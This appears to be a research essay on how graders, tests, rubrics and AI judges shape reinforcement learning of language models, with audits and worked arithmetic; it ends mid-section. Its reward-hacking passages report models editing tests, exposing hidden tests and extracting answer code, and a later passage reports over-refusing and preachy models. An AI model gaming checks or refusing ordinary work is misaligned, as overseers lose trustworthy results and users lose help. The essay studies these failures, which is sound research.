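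False rejections mostly slow training. In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved as usual. This kind of workaround fails if the grader rejects everything on some topic, because then no answer on that topic earns a reward.

False passes did lasting damage. When the grader also accepted answers that were close, the share of wrong answers that passed rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, and the model's accuracy stalled below the level it reached with a perfect grader. In another test, any answer containing the word "python" passed. The model learned to write something that looked like code, followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it but still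 did the calculations, so its accuracy stalled but did not collapse.

The grader's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much it would harm the model. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the model ended up worse because it learned to overestimate or underestimate.

Random errors are much less harmful. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show mathematically that if a grader errs at random, training still improves the model as long as

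share of right work that passes − share of wrong work that passes > 0

A smaller positive gap slows training but does not change the final result. If the gap is negative, training makes the model worse. The paper's experiments on Python tasks, with errors added at random, showed the same turning point at zero. But real graders' errors are rarely random. For example, a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time.

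### Why harder tasks need better graders

Suppose a model really solves a task in a share *p* of its attempts. The grader never rejects right work, but it passes a share *f* of wrong work. Then *p* of all attempts are right and pass, and (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. The share of passed work that is correct is therefore

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 2% of attempts at a task are right (*p* = 2%), 1,000 attempts produce 20 right ones and 980 wrong ones. If the grader passes 1% of the wrong attempts (*f* = 1%), about 10 of them pass along with the 20 right ones, so 67% of the passed work is correct. If *f* is 5%, 49 wrong attempts pass and the correct share drops to 29%.

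| True success rate | Correct share if *f* = 0.1% | Correct share if *f* = 1% | Correct share if *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 69% |
| 2% | 95% | 67% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |

If a developer wants 90% of the work that passes to be correct, the grader can pass up to 11% of incorrect attempts on a task that the model solves half the time, but only about 0.2% on a task that it solves 2% of the time. Using more compute to sample attempts until one passes doesn't help. If the grader passes 5% of incorrect attempts on the harder task, the first attempt to pass has a 29% chance of being correct, regardless of how many attempts the developer can run.

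This formula depends on how hard a task is for the model in training, so a developer who always picks tasks that the model solves 2% of the time needs the same false-pass rate for every generation of models. But that rate may become harder to achieve, since Rad and colleagues expect tests to cover less of what matters as programming problems get more difficult.

Real graders often fall short of these standards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), the original tests for 257 programming problems passed an average of 8.27% of wrong solutions. At that rate, if 2% of all solutions were correct, only about 20% of those that passed would be correct.

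In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took AI-written programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with stricter tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. This difference could arise even if LiveCodeBench's tests were equally reliable for both. If they passed 25% of wrong solutions at each difficulty, the results would fit models that correctly solved 50% of the medium problems and 27% of the hard ones.

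The usual screen for difficulty does not catch these tasks. If a model cannot do a task but the grader passes 5% of wrong work, the task appears to have a 5% pass rate, which is above the 2–3% minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. There is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 attempts passes, so the developer would keep the task even though every passing attempt is wrong.

The harm depends on how the developer uses the attempts that pass. If it saves them as demonstrations, the model imitates any mistakes they contain. Scattered false passes matter less in RL. With a false-pass rate of 5%, a correct attempt is still 20 times as likely to earn a reward as an incorrect one, which easily meets Rad and colleagues' condition.

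Training treats a trick that passes every time as another correct solution. Rad and colleagues find that when several approaches all earn the reward, the most common one at the start eventually takes over. If 4.9% of attempts use the trick and 2% really solve the task, the trick starts out more than twice as common as real solutions.

### How training raises the false-pass rate

The false-pass rate is the share of a model's wrong attempts that pass the grader, so it depends on both the model and the grader. Training makes passing attempts more common, including wrong ones.

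Suppose the 49 wrong attempts that pass in the example all use the same trick. After some training, 1,000 new attempts might include 40 real solutions, 200 uses of the trick and 760 other mistakes. The false-pass rate would rise from 5% to 21%, and the correct share of passed work would fall from 29% to 17%. But the overall pass rate would rise from 7% to 24%, which would look like rapid progress.

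Testing a grader on a fixed set of answers can miss that it is exploitable. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained language models to grade mathematics, and some became more accurate on such a test but easier to exploit during RL. Empty characters or garbled text could fool every tested grader that wrote out its reasoning, while graders that gave only a verdict were notably harder to fool.

The false-pass rate does not always rise during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 short Python tasks. Some runs based the reward on the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and others on about 105 automatically generated tests per task. False passes became no more common during training, although the weaker original tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points and about half of the false passes were real bugs. After 400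 steps, the models trained with the stronger tests were only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks. Two smaller models from other developers gave similar results.

Most of these bugs seem to have been honest mistakes that the models already made before training. Each missing test let a particular bug earn a reward on a particular task, whereas Egashira and colleagues' tricks worked on every sum, so the model earned a reward for the same habit thousands of times. This repetition probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Model size may matter too, since a model with 1.5 billion weights may be too weak to find a general trick in a coding environment.

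### Reward hacking in leading models

Stronger models do find such tricks. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the program. Anthropic reduced the problem in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and closer monitoring.

Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One described models that looked up a solution online, or opened a later version of the code repository that already contained the fix. A founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of work. Barber and Denain also note that models had become better at not cheating over the previous year.

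That improvement did not carry over to every later model. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating.

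| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and excluding runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

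These results come from testing a finished model, so they don't show how much it cheated in training. But they do show a danger for automated research, because a company that uses test scores to choose between training methods could pick the one whose model cheats better. If AI systems run thousands of such comparisons, people will have time to check only a few.

Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production RL. According to Zhang's summary, a model that learns to hack can become misaligned much more broadly, behaving in ways its developers don't want in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a weaker effect. Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding answers that changed, skipped or cheated the tests, and examined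 a version of o3-mini that had learned to hack rewards. Both models scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment, though there was some bad behaviour on other tests.

Zhang suggests, but did not test, that accidental bugs may not have this effect, because the model is not doing anything that looks like cheating. This matters for takeoff because the trained model may write the tasks and graders for its successor. If learning to cheat makes a model less trustworthy in general, a flawed grader in one generation could lead to worse graders in the next.

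### Audits of graders that people made

Graders built by people can also have serious flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software problems. The company's o3 model had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

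Most of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details the problem description didn't mention. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of it.

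Human programmers wrote these tests for their own changes to open-source software. Before releasing the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI paid for an unusually thorough review in which three experts checked every problem separately. At least one problem in six was still flawed.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents with human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and groups of five engineers judged 34.1%.

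False passes are common too. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan (2026) of SWE-bench Verified and a set of RL coding tasks, which found that 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Each of these tasks has a gap that a model could learn to exploit, though the figure doesn't measure what share of wrong solutions pass.

A bad test can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was missing from the task description, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. In training, such a test would reward a model for remembering the original fix.

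Wrong answer keys measurably harm training. Some earlier studies concluded that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the data behind one of these results were right. With those removed, a model trained on wrong answers scored 8–10% lower on mathematics tests than one trained on right answers. They also found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 database-query tasks written by people. Models trained on the uncorrected tasks were 5–12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

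The audits help the case for automation in one way, since AI-written graders only have to match a human standard that is lower than it seemed. But the tests in public benchmarks may be worse than the private ones AI companies use for training. And a standard that was good enough for tasks models solve half the time would be too low for tasks they solve 2% of the time.

### When AI writes the grader

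A grader that an AI system writes can make the same mistakes as the model it trains. Suppose the builder treats 1900 as a leap year and writes a test that expects the date-handling library to accept 29 February 1900. If the model in training makes the same error, its wrong program passes and a correct one fails. On this task the gap in Rad and colleagues' condition is negative, so training makes the model worse, and more attempts would only strengthen the mistake.

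Ma and colleagues measured how well AI-written tests catch errors. They collected 1,840 competition problems with an average of about 37 wrong human solutions each, and had three openly available models write 50 tests per problem. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions, and they caught every known wrong solution for fewer than 10% of the problems. If only 2% of the work being graded is correct and the grader misses 40% of the wrong work, only about 5% of the work that passes would be correct.

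The models' own solutions passed these tests easily. Where official tests were available, the models did much better on the tests they had written than on the official ones. Ma and colleagues also found that the models made similar errors, while human errors varied widely, so tests based on the models' errors missed many human ones.

Writing more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem. Let *d* be the chance that one test catches a given bug, and let *ρ* measure how strongly the tests' results are correlated. Ma and colleagues estimate that as the number of tests grows, the chance of catching the bug approaches

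1 − (1 − *d*)^(1/*ρ*)

If *d* is 30% and *ρ* is 0.2, the limit on the detection rate is 83%, and thousands of tests would be only about as effective as five independent ones. The detection rate levelled off in this way when Ma and colleagues generated large numbers of random tests.

The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before, and current ones should write better tests. But the model in training improves too, and Zhang cites research by Zhou and colleagues (2025) which found that stronger models make errors that are harder for a grader to detect. Zhang also asked two leading models to judge incorrect programs that they had written themselves and that had passed weak tests. They were poor at recognising the errors, and even the best judge did far worse than it had on a weaker model's errors. That test covers only two models and one set of simple tasks, but it suggests that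 tests written by a better model will not automatically catch the errors of a better model in training.

### Making graders harder to exploit

Running a reference solution gives the right output for any input, but the builder still has to choose inputs that expose mistakes. Ma and colleagues improved this choice by giving a model correct human solutions and wrong human submissions. Their method caught 90.6% of wrong solutions, but it caught every known wrong solution for only 32.6% of problems. It also needs wrong human submissions, which are available for programming competitions but not for most kinds of work.

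Adding tests can only lower the false-pass rate, but it can raise the number of false rejections. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, generated tests cut the average false-pass rate from 8.27% to 2.11% but rejected some correct solutions on 134 of the 257 problems. Adding tests is often still worthwhile, because false rejections usually only slow training. If 2% of attempted solutions are correct, the lower false-pass rate would raise the share of passing solutions that are correct from 20% to about 49%, as long as the tests rejected few correct ones.

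In web environments, a grader can check what an action changed. Zhang and colleagues' graders for generated websites read the site's stored records, so a page that looks like an order confirmation earns the agent no reward unless the order is in the database.

A developer can also have one AI system attack a grader and another repair it, and repeat this until the known tricks stop working. Zhang lists several such systems from 2026. These systems let developers use compute to solve part of the problem. If a trick turns up once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. A model that sets out to cheat should need fewer than one that finds the trick by accident. But the attacker needs some way to tell a trick from a real solution, and it may miss the same flaws that the builder missed.

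Held-out checks can reveal false passes, but they don't prevent them. The developer keeps a second, stronger grader out of the training loop and uses it on a sample of attempts. If the reward keeps rising while the second score stays flat, the model has probably found a trick. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader in training itself, for one step in ten. This mostly fixed the runs that had stalled, but the runs that had collapsed needed the perfect grader every second step. A developer could therefore afford an expensive grader, such as a human expert, if it used that grader rarely and the tricks did not conflict with the real task. But if the developer repeatedly adjusts training to do well on the held-out check, the model may come to exploit that check too.

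AI agents can help find broken tasks, but in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro they found fewer cases than engineers did of the error that does more damage in training, which is tests that let incomplete work pass. This was the problem engineers cited most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents, although the two groups flagged a similar number of tasks overall.

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof by fixed rules, so its false-pass rate is close to zero. A programmer can also write a formal specification of what a program should do, and a model can then write a program and prove that it meets the specification. The difficulty is then in writing the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, a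 model could prove that its program meets the specification even if the program always returns an empty list.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for AI-written graders relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. This is much truer for some tasks than for others.

Formal proofs are clearly easier to check than to find. A mathematician might search for years for a proof that a computer can check in minutes. The checker needs no insight into the subject, so a weak system can grade a much stronger one. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but that is usually far less work than proving it.

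It is partly true that a code patch is easier to check than to write. Running the tests takes seconds, but they cover only a sample of what the program might do. To write tests that catch every serious mistake, the builder has to understand the right behaviour in unusual cases, which is often the hardest part of the repair. The advantage of checking also seems to shrink for larger programs. Zhang cites a 2026 study of long coding jobs by Zhao and colleagues, in which a gap in verification widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many solutions may pass the tests while some have a better design, and the tests don't measure that difference.

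A company can check a research plan by carrying it out, but this takes compute and the result depends partly on luck. Suppose 2% of a thousand proposed training methods work, and an experiment gives a positive result for all of these and for 5% of the rest. Then 69 methods would pass, of which only 20, or 29%, work. Repeating the experiment on those 69 would add only 7% to the number of experiments, and would leave the 20 that work and two or three that don't, raising the share that work to 89%.

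When a grader's errors are due to chance, repeating the test makes the grader much better for a modest amount of extra compute. Repetition does not help if the error is systematic, as when a method works on small models but fails on large ones. The company then has to run the test at full scale, which may take as much compute as using the method. Some plans also matter mainly because of the later ideas they lead to, and no single experiment measures that.

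A long-run business decision is the hardest of the four to check. Suppose a company decides to enter a new market, where good decisions of this kind succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 50%. The company learns the result after five years and never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed out. It would need about 200 comparable decisions to tell with reasonable confidence whether a decision-maker's success rate was 60% or 50%.

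In Rad and colleagues' terms, the gap between right and wrong work is only 0.1. A model could in principle learn from such a grader, but at least ten times more slowly than from a perfect one, and every set of attempts would take five years. To train the model sooner, the company needs a grader that can judge the decision before the result is known. A grader that does this reliably already has most of the skill the model is supposed to learn.

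## AI feedback in place of human judgment

No program can test legal advice or a doctor's reply to a worried parent. For work like this, people have traditionally set the criteria for a good answer, judged whether each answer met them, and checked for grading errors and fixed their causes. AI systems have taken over most of the judging, but much less of the other two jobs.

### Learning from people's choices

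Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first widely used way to train language models on such work. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

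If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns a higher probability to the choices people made. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so the scores show which answer is better but not whether either is good enough.

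The developer then uses the score as the reward in RL. Tens of thousands of human comparisons are enough to train a reward model that can grade any number of attempts, so people judge only a sample. They also supply the grading criteria without ever writing them down.

Mistakes in the criteria used to label training data are hard to correct, because changing what a reward model favours means collecting new labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's crowd workers tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the resulting models often refused to discuss anything controversial. A reward model may need new labels even if the criteria stay the same, because it learned from an early model's answers and becomes what *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) calls "stale" as the model in training changes.

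### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harmfulness with 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. Under one principle, the model chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these and a model the rest. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Asked to criticise its answer, the model points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. Asked to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The model criticised and revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time using a principle drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model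 on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each prompt. Another model chose between them using one of the principles, and its probabilities for the two answers, such as 80% and 20%, became the label. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then ran RL as before.

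Crowd workers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both qualities. But the test favoured the new method, because Anthropic asked these workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, and the human labels were collected before it introduced that instruction. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better criteria rather than from AI judgment.

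AI made every judgment about harm in this experiment, but people still wrote the criteria and corrected the judge. When training ran too long, the model became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies. The researchers noticed this and rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which took far less work than collecting thousands of new labels.

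### AI and human labels compared

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI feedback directly. They trained small models to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful or harmless conversations, using labels from either people or a larger model, Google's PaLM 2 Large.

Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained with AI feedback to those from a fine-tuned model without RL 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained with human feedback. When evaluators compared the two feedback-trained models directly, they preferred each half the time. Results for helpful conversation were similar. Evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless with AI feedback and 76% with human feedback. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

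The labelling model also did not have to be stronger than the model being trained. When a model rated its own answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10 and then trained on those ratings, evaluators preferred the retrained model to the original 66% of the time.

The AI's labels for summaries matched human choices 78% of the time, slightly above the 73–77% agreement among people. But Lee and colleagues had kept only comparisons in which the human annotator was highly confident, so the AI probably faced an easier set. The model tended to favour an answer based on whether it came first or second, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

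Most people can tell whether a summary of a Reddit post is good, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that only specialists can judge. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

### Judges after 2023

Developers have kept and extended the idea since both experiments. Anthropic reports that Claude uses its current constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, which can then help train later versions. The constitution has also grown, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the version published that January at over 35,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words.

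*Self-rewarding* models don't use a separate judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one model answers requests, grades its own answers according to a prompt, and trains on preferences based on those grades. The improved model then repeats the process. Both its answers and its grading improved over several rounds, though according to the paper, the improvement will probably level off in realistic settings.

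People write the grading prompt, but nobody outside the loop corrects the judge's grades. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its own answer. This reward is higher for answers the model was already likely to give, so it could lead to the eventual decline that He and colleagues found in models rewarded for their own confidence.

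### How a rubric becomes a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each task its own rubric, have a judge model check every item, and then compute

reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall items, which are about avoiding a common error, have a weight of 0.9.

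Suppose a parent writes that her six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks whether she can wait until morning. A baby this young with a fever needs urgent medical care. A short answer tells her in plain words to take the baby to hospital now. A longer one clearly explains the risks and the danger signs, but says that waiting is fine if the baby seems well. The rubric below is invented but uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights.

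| Item | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby needs medical care now (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids suggesting a dose of medicine (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
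| **Reward** | 3.6 in total | 2.2 / 3.6 = 0.61 | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 |

The dangerous answer scores higher, so training would make answers like it more common, even if the judge checked every item correctly. Raising the essential item's weight to 3 would fix this case, since the dangerous answer would then score 0.46 and the other answer 0.75, but someone has to know that this item matters so much more than the rest.

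Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates an answer's underlying quality from the pattern of rubric items it meets, as a statistician might analyse an exam. This raised average scores on four tests by 1.7 points compared with a standard training method.

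### Who writes the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether models can write the rubrics. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to *Medmarks* (2026). They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
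|---|---|
| Judge's grade without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that was given a good reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own. But a reference answer already contains much of the expertise, so someone still has to write, or at least approve, an answer instead of writing criteria. Rubrics written without a reference answer still produced most of the gain. However, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the grades in the paper's main tests, so the trained models may have partly learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

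*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a harder test, shows a much larger gap. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Models had to pick the answer people preferred, using no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves, or a rubric written by human experts. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
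|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

More compute did not improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the model generated 32 rubrics per question instead of 4. Across five automatic methods of writing rubrics, the models recovered only 26–54% of the criteria humans wrote, and more than half of the models' criteria matched none of the human ones.

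The omissions were often about what a good answer should not do. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required a request for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%.

Even with human rubrics, the judges were wrong at least 15% of the time. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

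These results conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' less than they seem to. *RubricBench* consists of cases selected to mislead judges, while training averages over thousands of mostly ordinary cases, where obvious criteria are often good enough. But as models learn to meet those criteria, the remaining differences between their answers may look more like those in *RubricBench*.

Newer methods try to get the missing criteria from existing human work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a rubric writer to find criteria on which expert writing beats the current model's, and then trains the model to meet them. This greatly improved a Qwen model's writing, but according to the paper, the rubrics do not yet fully capture expert quality. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) rewards a rubric writer when its rubric gives the preferred answer in a labelled pair the higher score.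 This method again relies on preference labels, but uses them to teach a model to write criteria. People can also edit rubrics that a model has drafted. In *RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents, people revised rubrics by GPT-5.1, mostly by making lenient or vague items stricter. The original rubrics gave scores close to those from the revised version.

### Do model judges agree with experts?

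Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. Raw agreement can mislead, because two graders who each pass 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those graders actually agree 84% of the time, kappa is 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

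An AI judge can hardly match experts who disagree with one another, so the useful comparison is between its agreement with experts and the experts' agreement among themselves. *PRBench* (2025) made this comparison for law and finance, *What Users Cannot See* (2026) for emotional support, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) for attempts to find scientific laws, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) for reports on research by AI systems. For HealthBench, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites figures from the benchmark's developers.

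| Work | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Law and finance | Kappa 0.54–0.61 | Kappa 0.59 |
| Emotional support | Kappa 0.63–0.72 | Kappa 0.40–0.80 |
| Scientific laws | Kappa 0.77–0.84 | Kappa 0.62–0.91 |
| AI research reports | 68% | 58% |
| Health conversations | 55–75% | 55–75% |

On these measures, a good model judge is about as reliable as one more expert. But some studies compare the judge with the average or consensus of several experts, which removes individual quirks and makes agreement easier to reach. Results can also depend heavily on the standard used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% in 13 studies, but in one of them the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority only 51% of the time. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), older open models reached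 only fair agreement with a legal expert on 30 court documents and often contradicted one another.

A judge that only matches one expert also has room to improve. Suppose each question has a right answer and experts make independent mistakes. If two experts agree 75% of the time, each is right about 85% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with either of them 85% of the time. For the research reports, the same calculation gives a maximum of 70%. The judge's 68% is close to that, but the study covered only ten pairs of reports, and the uncertainty range is 54% to 80%.

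Experts' disagreements are also hard to remove. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion for another 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer questions would help only a little, however, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation.

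### Shared errors and favouritism

Systematic errors harm training more than random ones, and an agreement rate does not show how many of a judge's errors are systematic. Different physicians tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas a single model judge repeats its own mistakes.

Model judges have well-known tendencies to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own output. Rubrics don't fully remove this self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures it with a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours its own work. On coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge recognised as its own. The bias also grew with answer length. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour related or similar models, though some of that preference may be deserved, because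 the favoured answers are sometimes better.

Favouritism matters less in RL than in a contest between companies' models. The training method described earlier compares a model's attempts only with one another, so an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. But if the judge gives a larger bonus to the attempts closest to its own style, training rewards the model for sounding more like the judge.

### Does human input shrink or move?

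On an optimistic reading, written principles can replace human labels almost entirely. Bai and colleagues turned 16 principles into 182,831 labels, and one person can read even Anthropic's much longer constitution in a few hours. Judging is also cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which the judge cost about $12. Based on the run's settings, the judge graded about 12,800 attempts, giving around 95,000 verdicts on single criteria.

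The other reading is that experts now apply their judgment beforehand, by writing rubrics, and afterwards, by checking them. Experts had written the criteria used in that $12 run, about 3,000 for 402 prompts. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cost of writing medical rubrics by hand prohibitive. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold describes how experts at the data company Mercor consult others in their field before writing rubrics. ChinaTalk reports that vendors may hire management consultants and designers to define a good slide deck.

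Experts can't always settle the criteria, either. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to write rubrics for jokes, and had trouble because people find different things funny.

It is unclear how scarce this work is. If writing a rubric takes half an hour, the 5,000 in HealthBench would take 2,500 hours, or a little over a year of one person's full-time work. A large company could afford that in hundreds of fields. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another interviewee wondered how to make sure that contractors aren't using language models. If they are, a developer paying for an independent human standard may be getting another model's output instead.

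A small amount of human judgment may correct much of an AI judge's error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes research on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, which provably recovers human preferences under certain assumptions. This works only while people can still recognise the better answer and the human-labelled sample includes the cases where the AI judge is wrong.

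The evidence so far suggests that AI feedback can replace human judgment of individual cases, but that people are still needed to write criteria and make corrections. Whether this will last depends on how quickly models learn to write good criteria. In *RubricBench*, models judged better with human rubrics than with their own, by 27 points for GPT-4o-mini (2024), 28 for GPT-5.1 and 22 for Gemini 3 Pro (both late 2025). The newer models judged better with either kind of rubric, but the gap hardly closed. A much smaller gap for models from late 2026, on new questions they had not seen in training, would be good evidence that experts are becoming less necessary.

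A more direct test would train two copies of a leading model, one with expert-written rubrics and one with rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers. Experts would then grade the results without knowing which copy produced them. Gunjal and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but it used a small model and an AI judge.

AI companies could also count the hours that experts spend writing and checking rubrics for each new model. If those hours fell with each generation while independent experts rated each model's work more highly than the last's, AI would be replacing expert judgment. If the hours stayed level or rose, companies would still have to buy human judgment for every new model.

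## How takeoff models account for generated data

Takeoff models, which forecast how quickly AI would improve once it does much of the research, can account for generated data by counting the compute used to make it. When AI systems make training data without human help, the developer pays only for computing time. A forecaster can add this compute to the compute used for training and still predict capability from effective compute alone. This works only if making the data requires nothing but compute, and if the forecaster doesn't also count the data's benefit as an improvement in algorithms.

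### Adding data to the training bill

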